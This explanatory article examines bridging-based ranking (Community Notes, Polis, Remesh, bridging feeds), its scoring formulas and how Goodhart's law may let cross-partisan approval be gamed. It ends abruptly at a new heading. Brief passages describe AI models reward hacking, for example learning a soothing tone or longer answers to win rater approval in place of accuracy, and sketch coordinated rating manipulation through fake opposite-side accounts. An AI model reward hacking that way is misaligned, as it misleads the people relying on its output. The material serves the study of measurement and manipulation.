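# Bridging-based ranking and Goodhart's law: can cross-partisan approval be gamed?

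## What is bridging-based ranking, and why might Goodhart's law apply to it?

Bridging-based ranking is a way of choosing what people see online that favours items valued by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which contributors write short corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears publicly only after raters with differing viewpoints have found it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have built similar features, and researchers have tried related methods on whole social media feeds.

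Supporters hope that bridging-based ranking will make public argument less hostile and better informed. Software cannot rank items by that goal directly, so it uses a bridging score, which measures how far people value an item across a divide. People will try to raise any score that brings them attention, and a score tends to become a less reliable measure when they do. This tendency, known as Goodhart's law, is the reason to ask whether people can game cross-partisan approval.

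### Ranking by engagement

A recommender, or recommender system, is software that selects a few items from a large pool and orders them for one person. The Facebook feed, TikTok's For You page and YouTube's video suggestions all use recommenders. Most large recommenders rely on engagement-based ranking. For each candidate post, the software predicts how likely the user is to click, like, reply or share, and how long they will keep looking. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has set, adds the results and ranks the posts by their totals. This method suits the company's business because longer visits mean more advertising.

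The weights a recommender gives to likes and replies can change which article it ranks first. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) describes two hypothetical articles about immigration, one likely to widen the divide between opposing sides and the other likely to narrow it. Some invented numbers show how a recommender might choose between them if it counted one reply as ten likes. The conciliatory article has a 12% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.12 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.22. The inflammatory article has an 8% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.08 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.48. The inflammatory article ranks higher although fewer people like it, and this can happen even if nobody at the company prefers anger.

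Ovadya's complaint is about a feedback loop. People attend to threats and enemies, for good evolutionary reasons. Divisive content therefore draws engagement, the recommender rewards it with more attention, and anyone who wants money, status or power has a reason to make more of it. That includes politicians and journalists. On this view the most important effect of a recommender may be on what people produce, more than on which existing posts they happen to see. (The same reasoning applies to any replacement. If a feed rewards bridging, people will start making whatever the feed counts as bridging.)

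Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for the loop in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* before describing their own experiment. Earlier studies found that sensational, moralising and toxic posts get more engagement, as do attacks on the other side, and a field experiment provided causal evidence for toxic posts. The evidence that this makes the public more hostile is weaker. Researchers working with Meta put Facebook and Instagram feeds into chronological order, switched off reshares, or demoted posts from like-minded political sources, and none of these changes affected polarisation. However, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to push polarising posts down people's X feeds, and polarisation fell within ten days.

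So there is stronger evidence that divisive posts attract engagement than that engagement-based ranking has made people dislike each other. Ovadya acknowledged in 2022 that academics disagreed about whether ranking had this effect, partly because platforms gave them so little data. But the Meta studies provide little evidence for or against bridging, since none of them filled the feed with bridging posts.

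### The proposal

Ovadya did not think a chronological feed would help much, since ranking by recency rewards whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own ranking would give them more control, but Ovadya doubted that it would change writers' incentives.

The alternative, bridging-based ranking, rewards content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive topics. Ovadya illustrated it with two imaginary parties, green and blue. When Igor, a green, opens a feed, an engagement-based recommender in effect infers Igor's party from past reactions and orders the posts by what greens respond to. A bridging recommender starts the feed with the one post that members of both parties liked, even though no green wrote it, and ends it with the post that divides the parties most. It can do this from the pattern of reactions alone, without analyzing the posts'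 content, which is useful in countries whose languages the platforms' text-analysis tools handle badly.

A bridging recommender selects posts that both sides already like, whoever wrote them. This is easy to confuse with showing people more posts from the other side, which Ovadya warned against, citing evidence from 2018 that such exposure can increase polarisation.

Later work extended the idea from feeds to anything that directs people's attention, including a human facilitator running a citizens' meeting. It also defined bridging by results, so a system is bridging to the extent that its choices increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, which leaves room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. People may still disagree, but they should understand and trust each other more.

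A feed can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. A feed full of posts that both parties like uses the bridging method, but it might have no bridging effect.

### What is the score supposed to stand for?

In measurement, the target is what the designer wants, and the proxy is the measurable stand-in that the system optimises. Bridging systems nearly always use some form of approval from opposed groups as the proxy, but their targets differ more than you would expect from the shared name.

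One possible goal of bridging-based ranking is mutual understanding and trust, where each side has a fair picture of why the other thinks as it does and expects it to argue in good faith. Another is less hostility. Researchers usually measure this as affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters. They ask people to rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and take the gap between the two ratings. Community Notes aims to give readers of misleading posts accurate context, whether or not this reduces hostility.

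Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative feeds and, in the pooled results, found a slight fall in affective polarisation but no effect on empathy for the other side or on knowledge of the news.

Approval from both sides also differs from each of the targets. Democrats and Republicans can both enjoy a puppy video without learning anything about each other. Content that repeats a false belief, or a prejudice against a third group, will look fine to both sides if both share it. Shared appeal here means anything that makes both sides approve of an item without serving the target. An item can also serve the target without winning approval from both sides. A fair account of an opponent's reasoning may annoy readers on both sides, and a correct note may fail because one side does not want to hear it. Mündges (2026) argues in the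 opinion piece *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that the need for consensus gives partisans an effective veto, and that accurate notes on very viral posts routinely stay hidden as a result.

Poynter (2025) pointed out that the only test of a note is whether people with a variety of perspectives called it helpful. There is no separate measure of accuracy, so nothing else in the system catches an inaccurate note that these people call helpful.

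Approval is still a reasonable proxy. When someone approves of a statement that goes against their own politics, that is a little evidence that the statement is fair. Ovadya cited early research on Birdwatch, as Community Notes was then called, in which the ratings of enough users matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly closely. But that was a small pilot, and few people had much reason to manipulate it. It is harder to know whether the ratings would still match once people do have a reason.

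### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises the proxy. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control.

Suppose a call centre manager wants customers to get their problems solved, and notices that the best staff also finish the most calls per hour. The correlation is real, because people who know the product solve problems quickly. The manager then starts paying a bonus for calls per hour, and staff find a much easier way to finish a call, which is to hang up on anyone with a difficult problem. Calls per hour go up but fewer problems get solved, because the number was informative only while it depended mainly on skill.

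YouTube's recommender is one example. Until 2012, the company measured success mainly by the number of video views. Views are a poor guide to whether people liked what they watched, because a misleading title or thumbnail can win a view from somebody who leaves after ten seconds. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, which, according to Ovadya, encouraged people to make longer videos. Goodhart's law can apply even when people act in good faith, as these creators mostly did when they made the kind of videos the recommender rewarded.

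Reward hacking is the machine learning version of the problem. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting it to earn more of some numerical reward. Sometimes the model scores well without doing what the developers meant to encourage. A model that earns reward whenever both sides call its note helpful might learn to check facts more carefully, but it might also learn to use a soothing tone and avoid the awkward part of the question. If raters respond equally well to both behaviors, both earn the same reward.

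Bridging does have one apparent defence that an ordinary popularity score lacks. A partisan who recruits a thousand like-minded friends gets a thousand likes, and under engagement-based ranking that may be plenty. Under bridging it should count for little, because the missing ingredient is approval from the other side. This makes the crudest kind of gaming harder. It does not rule out shared appeal, and it does not rule out accounts that only pretend to belong to the other side. (Theorists distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.)

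### Where bridging is in use

Community Notes on X remains the main example of bridging-based ranking. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) explains that a note shows on a post only after enough raters with diverse perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to figures that Mündges quotes. In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that notes had failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

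Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. By September 2026 the company counted more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. Mündges takes the 50,000 to mean published notes, or about one for every 28 contributors. In the EU, fact-checking labels went onto about 49 million items on Meta's services during 2025. The gap is enormous, though the comparison slightly favors fact-checking because software copies its labels to duplicates of the same claim, while notes must be approved post by post. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reported that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

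Meta is also testing the feature in sixteen Latin American countries, including Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela, according to *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (Hutchinson, 2026). Users there can sign up as contributors, but no notes will be visible to the public during the test, and independent fact-checking continues. X publishes its algorithm and its notes data, but Meta had published neither when Poynter looked in April 2025, a difference that matters for any study of gaming.

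TikTok's version is called Footnotes. In July 2025, *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* (Presser, 2025) announced that nearly 80,000 American users had qualified to contribute and that the first approved footnotes would appear within weeks. An Indicator writer who reviewed 100 proposed footnotes soon afterwards doubted that the feature would be a runaway success (*I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to*).

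YouTube began letting eligible viewers add notes to videos in 2024. According to YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*, a note is more likely to appear if many people who rated notes differently in the past now agree that it is helpful. YouTube's *Write notes on videos* says that the raters are third-party evaluators rather than ordinary viewers, which presumably makes it harder for an organised crowd to join them.

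In 2022, Ovadya described two uses outside social media. Polis is software for large public consultations. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software highlights statements supported by groups that otherwise vote differently. Taiwan had used it in making policy. The United Nations had used a comparable tool, Remesh, to find views shared across the divides in war-torn Libya.

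The evidence on bridging-based ranking is thinnest for feeds. In 2022 Ovadya saw reasons to believe Facebook had begun ranking comments by whether diverse audiences reacted well to them, but knew of no perfect public example of bridging-based ranking. In June 2025 X started a pilot to identify posts, as opposed to notes, that people with differing opinions like, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Social Media Today reported that contributors' ratings in the pilot did not affect a post's reach, though X left open using them to spotlight posts later.

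Stray and colleagues altered the desktop feeds of people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 participants split between five alternative rankings and a control group. Only one of the five, Diverse Approval, selected posts for their appeal to both parties. Its 1,433 participants saw political posts that a language model had rated "valuable, interesting, and engaging" for both the average Republican and the average Democrat, so the posts did not need approval from actual members of either party. Two of the other rankings favoured posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Another recommended posts that break political stereotypes, and the last added news from credible outlets. The results therefore bear on bridging in a broad sense, but only some of them bear on cross-partisan approval as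 a score.

### Gating a note and ranking a feed

Nearly all the working examples on social media use the bridging score to determine whether a short text may appear next to a post, not to rank the post itself. A note on Meta's platforms does not reduce the post's distribution. A footnote on TikTok does not change the video's ranking either, according to Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes*. Using the same kind of score to rank a whole feed would give it much more influence, since it would then help determine which posts people see at all.

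The incentives differ as well. Once a note clears the threshold, it becomes public, and a higher score gains it little. In a feed, a higher score can always move a post further up, so there is always a reason to raise it. Notes have to address a particular claim, which limits how much a writer can gain from being charming, whereas a post can be about any subject, including one that nearly everyone finds pleasant. Many people who post also earn their living from attention, unlike most volunteer note writers.

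A note is probably easier to game than a popular post in one respect, because a fairly small number of ratings can decide whether it is shown, while a popular post collects reactions from thousands of people. Evidence from notes therefore applies only partly to feeds. It is most informative about organised manipulation of ratings and least informative about what creators would do if feeds rewarded bridging.

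Pressure on a bridging score could come from coordinated users, who rate together or build up accounts that seem to belong to the other side of the divide. It could also come from creators, who learn by trial and error what both sides approve of, or from AI models trained on the ratings, which can try far more variations than any human writer would have the patience for.

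## How is a bridging score calculated?

Systems use several formulas to calculate bridging scores, and the choice of formula affects what coordinated users, creators or AI models could gain by aiming for a high score. Each formula starts from a table of reactions, with a row for every person and a column for every item, and turns each column into a single number. The formulas differ mainly in how they divide people into sides and in how much strong support from one side can make up for weak support from the other.

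### Scores for fixed groups

Ranking statements by their number of approvals tends to favor the largest group. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares rules for choosing statements in online consultations, including a plain count and a bridging rule that ranks each statement by its lowest approval rate in any political group. If 90% of a large party and 10% of a small one approve of a statement, it scores 10% under the bridging rule, regardless of the large party's size.

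Remesh, the consultation tool that the United Nations used in Libya, uses the same minimum. The organisers decide in advance which groups matter. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe using it in 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They expected unequal numbers from each side but wanted the sides to have equal influence. The minimum helps because a group's approval rate doesn't depend on its size. The process produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported.

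Polis infers its groups from participants' votes on one another's comments. It fills in each missing vote with the comment's average, then reduces each person's votes to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation between people as possible. These numbers place each participant on a map, with people who vote similarly close together. A clustering procedure divides the participants into a few groups, and the software multiplies the groups' approval rates for a comment to get its score.

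If A of the R voters in a group agreed with a comment, Polis calculates the group's agreement rate as (A + 1)/(R + 2) instead of A/R. A comment whose only vote in a group is favourable therefore gets a rate of 2/3 instead of 100%, which keeps comments with very few votes from ranking at the top.

Because the score multiplies the groups' approval rates, one small group united against a comment can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously, according to the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis. Suppose three groups approve of a comment at rates of 90%, 90% and 5%, and the hostile group makes up a tenth of the participants. About 81% of all participants approve, but the score is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.04. A comment with 75% approval in every group is less popular overall but scores 0.42.

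The minimum and the product can rank the same comments differently. *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, gives the example of 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and a comment that 60 of them approve of. If 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 approve, the approval rate is 0.6 in each group. The minimum is then 0.6, the highest possible with 60 approvers, and the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 30 people from each group approve instead, the rates are 3/7 and 1. The minimum drops to about 0.43, but the product rises to 3/7 × 1, also about 0.43, which is the highest possible product with 60 approvers.

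So the product is higher for the comment that 40 of the 70 people in the larger group did not approve of. This is because, for groups of a given size, the product rises and falls with the number of pairs made up of one approver from each group, which is 42 × 18 = 756 in the even case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the lopsided one. The lopsided comment is better if bridging means connecting as many people as possible across the divide, but the even one is better if it means that both groups like the comment equally. I don't think the word "bridging" settles which is meant, so a designer has to choose.

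Blair and colleagues also describe a family of scores with an adjustable setting, p. For two groups that make up shares w and 1 − w of the participants, with approval rates a₁ and a₂, the score is

(w·a₁^p + (1 − w)·a₂^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula gives overall approval, so the even and lopsided comments both score 0.6. As p falls, the less enthusiastic group counts for more. At p = −1 the lopsided comment scores about 0.52 while the even one stays at 0.6, and as p approaches minus infinity the score approaches the Remesh minimum. Popularity and bridging are therefore two ends of a scale, with many possible scores in between.

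### Which divide should count?

Polis and Remesh each score every comment against one division of the participants. Blair and colleagues' main objection is that a single division can miss others that matter. For example, a town might split between drivers and cyclists on one question and between homeowners and tenants on another. A comment could unite the drivers and cyclists while leaving the homeowners and tenants as far apart as before.

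Their alternative, the pairwise-disagreement score, uses every other comment as a possible divide. To score comment x, take some other comment y and split the participants into those who approve of y and those who don't. Let w be the share who approve of y, a₁ the approval rate of x among them, and a₂ the approval rate of x among everyone else. The score of x on this split is

4 · (w·a₁) · ((1 − w)·a₂)

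Each bracket is the share of all participants who approve of x and are on one side of y, and multiplying by 4 makes the score range from 0 to 1. The final score is the average over every y. On a 70/30 split, the comment with 30 approvers in each group scores 4 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.36, and the one with 42 and 18 scores 4 × 0.42 × 0.18 = 0.30, so on any one split this method ranks comments in the same order as Polis.

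A more intuitive way to get the same ranking is to take every pair of people who approve of comment x, work out the fraction of comments on which the two vote differently, and add up these fractions. If four people approve of x, another comment that splits them two against two separates four of the six pairs, a three-to-one split separates three, and a unanimous vote separates none. A comment scores well if it has many approvers who disagree about a lot of other comments.

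Blair and colleagues applied the scores to surveys in which French voters marked every presidential candidate they approved of, and the choice of partition made a large difference. In the 2007 data, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates, pairwise disagreement ranked the centrist François Bayrou first. The Polis score ranked him eleventh and Arlette Laguiller first, though her approvers were fewer and more alike than his. The clusters that the Polis method happened to find did not reflect Bayrou's broad support.

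Missing votes make this worse. When Blair and colleagues hid more than half of the French votes at random, the Polis ranking differed noticeably from the one based on complete data, while the pairwise-disagreement ranking changed little. When they instead hid votes to mimic the gaps left by Polis's system for choosing which comments to show, the Polis ranking at low levels of data was negatively correlated with the complete one. In the typical Polis conversation they looked at, participants had cast only about 15% of the possible votes.

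Pairwise disagreement also has a weakness, because it counts every comment equally as a divide. If participants submit twenty comments about parking and one about schools, agreement across the parking divide will dominate the score. Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to remove irrelevant comments and suggest giving platitudes and off-topic comments less weight. People who submit or moderate comments can therefore influence which divides the score measures.

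### The Community Notes model

Konya and colleagues encountered a related problem with the minimum. If the groups include every age band, gender and level of religiosity, a low estimate for a single subgroup is enough to rule out a statement, and that estimate may be wrong. They therefore drew up a second list of candidate statements using the method behind Community Notes, which doesn't require groups.

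That method is matrix factorisation, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, adapted from recommender systems. It explains each rating by a few learned numbers for the rater and the note. A rating of Helpful counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The model predicts the rating r that user u will give note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The term μ is a baseline that reflects how readily raters as a whole choose Helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is positive for generous raters and negative for harsh ones. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, place the rater and the note on the main axis of disagreement. The model predicts a better rating when the two factors have the same sign, which makes their product positive, and a worse one when the signs differ. The bridging score is the note intercept, i_n, the part of the note's ratings that neither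 viewpoint nor generosity explains.

A film service could use the same equation to predict which films you will enjoy. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, an ordinary recommender uses the product f_u·f_n to measure similarity and shows people the items closest to their own position. Community Notes estimates that product so that it can exclude it from a note's score. The score is the note intercept, which is the same for everybody, so users with opposite politics see the same notes.

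The software infers each person's factor from the ratings alone, without being told who is on the left or the right. It starts with rough values for all the numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the predictions closer to the actual ratings. If two people keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, giving them factors of opposite sign reduces the error, so the adjustments move their factors apart. The resulting axis reflects whatever disagreement best explains the ratings, and in American data it usually resembles party politics. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the choice of which end is positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all the factors leaves every prediction unchanged.

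The data are thin. In the pilot, the median note had four ratings and the median rater had given eight. With so little to go on, a model can fit the ratings it has almost perfectly by choosing extreme values that mean nothing. Wojcik and colleagues therefore used regularisation, which adds a penalty for large values. The software looks for the numbers that minimise

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²)

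where the sum covers all the ratings. They set λ_i, the penalty on intercepts, at 0.15 and λ_f, the penalty on factors, at 0.03. An intercept is thus five times as expensive as a factor of the same size. If either could explain a note's good ratings, the cheaper explanation is that the raters shared the note's viewpoint. The note gets credit for general helpfulness mainly when viewpoint can't account for its ratings.

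A note gets Helpful status if its intercept is at least 0.40 and counts as not helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the public data up to January 2025, about 60% of all ratings were Helpful, but only 8% of notes had Helpful status and 88% still needed more ratings.

In the 2022 version, the software ran this calculation twice. It first left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, fitted the model, and gave each note a provisional label. It then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes, and fitted the model again. These filters removed about half of the raters. They were meant to exclude careless people, but could also exclude a careful person who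 often disagreed with the provisional labels.

The model has only one factor per person, so it can represent only one axis of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but this only reduced the typical error in predicting held-back ratings from 0.076 to 0.073. The production system still uses one. Selvam and colleagues warn that with more axes the software might start bridging differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note. Goyal and colleagues report that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. These are decent reasons to use one axis, but the objection to a single partition applies here too. If people on the same side of the main axis disagree bitterly about vaccines, a note can score well without winning over both camps in that dispute.

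### Scoring a note by fitting a line

The full calculation estimates millions of numbers together, but the score of a single note is easier to understand. Suppose the values for the raters are already known. Subtract the general level and the rater's own intercept from each rating, and call the result the adjusted rating. The model now reduces to

adjusted rating = i_n + f_n · f_u

which is the equation of a straight line. Plot each rater as a point, with the rater factor along the horizontal axis and the adjusted rating up the vertical axis, and draw the line that fits the points best. Its slope is the note factor. Its height at zero, where a rater would lean neither way, is the note intercept. The score is therefore an estimate of how a perfectly neutral rater of average generosity would react, whether or not any such rater exists.

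For a simplified example, we can ignore the penalties for now and set both μ and every rater's intercept to 0.17, the average that Selvam and colleagues use. We place each rater at either −0.5 or +0.5. After subtracting μ and the intercept, a Helpful rating becomes 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66, and a Not Helpful rating becomes 0 − 0.17 − 0.17 = −0.34.

If everyone on both sides rates the note Helpful, all the points are at a height of 0.66. The line is therefore flat, and its intercept is 0.66, well above the 0.40 threshold.

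If everyone at +0.5 rates the note Helpful and everyone at −0.5 rates it Not Helpful, the line runs from −0.34 on the left to 0.66 on the right. Its height at viewpoint zero, the intercept, is 0.16, so the note stays hidden. The number of people on each side makes no difference, because the line passes through both sets of points. If the approvers were 80% of the raters, a simple average of the adjusted ratings would be 0.8 × 0.66 − 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.46, enough to show the note, but the intercept would still be 0.16. Recruiting more friends from one's own side therefore helps very little.

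Now suppose that everyone at +0.5 rates the note Helpful and nobody at −0.5 rates it. All the points sit in one place, and infinitely many lines pass through it. A flat line would give an intercept of 0.66, while a steep one could give zero. The penalties select the line that minimises 0.15 × intercept² + 0.03 × slope², subject to intercept + 0.5 × slope = 0.66. That line has a slope of about 0.73 and an intercept of about 0.29, so the note stays hidden. The line also implies that people at −0.5 would mostly reject the note, although none of them has rated it.

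Without the extra penalty on intercepts, the fitted line would have an intercept of about 0.53, and a note supported by only one side would appear in public. The intercept is lower when raters on the other side reject the note (0.16) than when they don't rate it (0.29).

The figure of 0.29 is calculated as if the line fits exactly, which is nearly true once a note has many ratings. Selvam and colleagues explain that in X's production system the penalty on a note is scaled to the average number of ratings per note and stays the same size however many ratings that note receives. The pull towards zero is therefore strongest for notes with few ratings. In the same simplified setting, a note with an average number of ratings, all Helpful and evenly divided between the sides, would score about 0.57. With a tenth as many ratings, the note would score about 0.26, too low for it to be shown yet.

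### What the line allows

The example also shows how the Community Notes score differs from a minimum or a product. With raters at −0.5 and +0.5 and no penalties, the intercept equals the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.34, so that average must be at least 74% for a note to reach 0.40. A note approved by 74% of each side would reach it, and so would a note approved by 100% of one side and 48% of the other. A minimum would rank the second note far lower. The Community Notes score gives the sides equal weight here but lets high approval on one side make up for lower approval on the other.

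Whether the two sides have equal weight depends on how far each is from zero. Suppose one group of raters is at −0.2, close to neutral, and another is at +0.8. If everyone in the near group rates a note Helpful and everyone in the far group rates it Not Helpful, the line falls from 0.66 at the near group to −0.34 at the far group, and its height at zero is 0.46. The line alone would pass this note, despite unanimous opposition from one side. X has a separate rule that would stop it, since a note needs at least four Helpful ratings from people on each side of zero. Still, a high intercept doesn't always mean that opponents agree, because people near the middle have a large influence on the line's height at zero.

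Some people are placed near the middle only because they have submitted few ratings. Goyal and colleagues point out that regularisation pulls a new rater's factor towards zero until there are enough ratings to show where the person belongs. A committed partisan with a short record can therefore look neutral. A rater's position is also just a summary of past ratings, and people can choose how they rate, so coordinated accounts might place themselves on both sides.

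Goyal and colleagues also object that, once the model has removed viewpoint, everyone's rating has the same influence. They describe the bridging score as the average of what remains of each rating. In the 80/20 example, removing viewpoint turns every rating into 0.16, so the average is 0.16. But a person who clicks at random leaves noise behind, and that noise counts as much as a careful rater's judgement. Goyal and colleagues propose multiplying i_n by an extra number for each rater, which measures how closely that rater's judgements follow the note scores after viewpoint is removed. On heavily rated notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, their model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the score a note would eventually get from many ratings, since the data don't independently record which notes were true.

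None of these formulas measures whether a note is true. A note that repeats a false belief held on both sides gets a flat, high line, just as a good note would. Wojcik and colleagues used a survey to check whether the selected notes informed people, which the intercept alone could not show.

### From ratings to a feed

Community Notes can wait for ratings, but a feed has to rank a new post before most people have seen it. Ordinary users also don't fill in a form about each post, so a bridging feed would have to use predicted reactions instead of ratings.

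Engagement-based ranking already depends on such predictions, as Meta confirms for Facebook's feed. A platform could turn them into a bridging score by predicting how likely a sample of users on each side would be to like a post, averaging the predictions within each side, and taking the minimum or the product of the two averages. Suppose a partisan post has a predicted like rate of 12% on one side and 1% on the other, while a second post has 5% on both. If the sides are the same size, the partisan post has the higher overall rate, 6.5% against 5%. But the second post ranks first when scored by the minimum, because its minimum is 5% and the partisan post's is 1%.

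The platform would still need to find out which side each user is on. It could ask them, or it could learn a factor for each user from past likes, much as Community Notes does from ratings. Wojcik and colleagues mention an early example of asking, a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts had likes from both self-declared Democrats and self-declared Republicans. The Diverse Approval feed didn't need this information because it used a language model's estimates in place of users' reactions.

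Predictions bring new sources of error. A Not Helpful rating is an explicit objection, but the absence of a like could mean that someone disagreed, was in a hurry or never saw the post. Feeds also tend to show political posts to people who already follow the author, so the platform may have plenty of data on one side's reactions and very little on the other's. It would then be partly guessing whether the other side approves, and a post could rank highly because the guess was wrong.

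The note intercept is the same for every user, so ranking a feed by it alone would give everyone the same list, including posts about sports they don't follow. To suit individual readers, a platform would have to combine the bridging score with its usual prediction of personal interest. The weight it gave to each would determine how much bridging affected what people saw.

### Approval and engagement from both sides

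The formulas combine reactions from different sides, but a designer must also choose which reactions to count. Cross-partisan approval means that people on both sides value an item, while cross-partisan engagement means only that they react to it. An item can get high cross-partisan engagement and low cross-partisan approval, because insulting opponents is one of the surest ways to make them react.

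Two hypothetical posts show how much this matters: an inflammatory one that delights side A and infuriates side B, and a conciliatory one that both sides like a little.

| Post and reaction | Side A | Side B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory, likes | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Conciliatory, likes | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Inflammatory, replies | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Conciliatory, replies | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

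Ranking posts by the lower of the two sides' like rates puts the conciliatory post first. Using reply rates instead puts the inflammatory post first, because side A replies to cheer and side B replies to protest. Combining likes and replies doesn't necessarily help. If one reply counts as much as ten likes, the inflammatory post scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.40 on side A and 0.005 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.505 on side B, so its minimum is 0.40. The conciliatory post scores only 0.04 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.09 on both sides. A company that applied a bridging formula to its existing engagement totals could therefore promote posts that provoke fights and present them as common ground.

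Replies are of limited use as a sign of approval because sarcasm makes it hard for software to tell friendly ones from hostile ones, and even a polite reply can express strong disagreement. Shares are also ambiguous. Sharing a post without comment is usually an endorsement, but people often quote a post with a comment to mock it, and someone who sends it privately to a friend may be endorsing or mocking it. Viewing time is an even weaker sign of approval, since people will watch something that appals them.

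Likes are the closest of these signals to approval, but they measure it less precisely than Community Notes ratings do. Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful and lets them give reasons. Someone who likes a post may agree with it, find it funny, or want to be nice to the person who wrote it. A platform could measure approval more directly by asking a sample of users whether a post was worth their time or treated the other side fairly. It would collect far fewer answers that way, and would have to train a model to predict the answers for the remaining posts.

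## Which kinds of gaming should a bridging score resist in theory?

In theory, bridging scores should strongly resist gaming that relies on approval from only one side, because they discount that approval. They should offer little resistance to gaming that uses content both sides like.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of proxy failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but have different causes.

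Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the target plus some noise, so the items that score highest tend to be lucky as well as good. Suppose ten contributors write equally good notes on the same post. Their scores will still differ because different raters happen to see each note, and the top score will overstate that note's quality. Any inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since a designer who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them. Community Notes does something similar when it pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

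Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for. Among ordinary political posts, the ones that both sides approve of may well be fairer, because insults and false accusations lose approval from some readers. But once a post has no insults or falsehoods, removing its political content may be the easiest way to gain more approval. The highest scores could then go to posts congratulating an Olympic athlete, which a designer who had studied only ordinary posts wouldn't expect.

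Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the target but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Long answers may be better on average because informative writers have more to say, but an AI model doesn't become more informative by learning to write longer answers. Similarly, careful fact-checkers may tend to write calmly and link to sources that the other side trusts. A calm tone is then a useful sign when choosing among existing notes, but it stops being useful once careless writers adopt it to win approval.

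Adversarial Goodhart requires other people who have their own goals. In the simplest bridging case, supporters of one party build up accounts that rate notes the way the other party's supporters do, then use those accounts to approve their own side's notes.

Some subtler kinds of gaming involve no fake ratings. If a feed promotes posts about rescued dogs because both parties like them, a pet food company can put its logo in such posts so that the ranking spreads its advert. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the cobra effect, where a reward leads people to produce more of the problem it was meant to reduce. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The pairwise-disagreement score that Blair and colleagues propose seems open to this, since an author could raise a comment's score by submitting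 new comments that split its approvers.

People can also make their work harder to judge. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this from gaming a fixed evaluation, where a more thorough evaluation helps. A contributor might write a note so technical that hardly any rater on either side could find its mistake, and adding more raters with similar knowledge would help little.

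*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) suggests that designers can make adversarial gaming harder by keeping the measure secret or partly random. However, secrecy makes a system harder to trust, which is a serious drawback for one meant to win the confidence of both political sides. X publishes its algorithm, so it has mostly given up this defence.

### A model of approval

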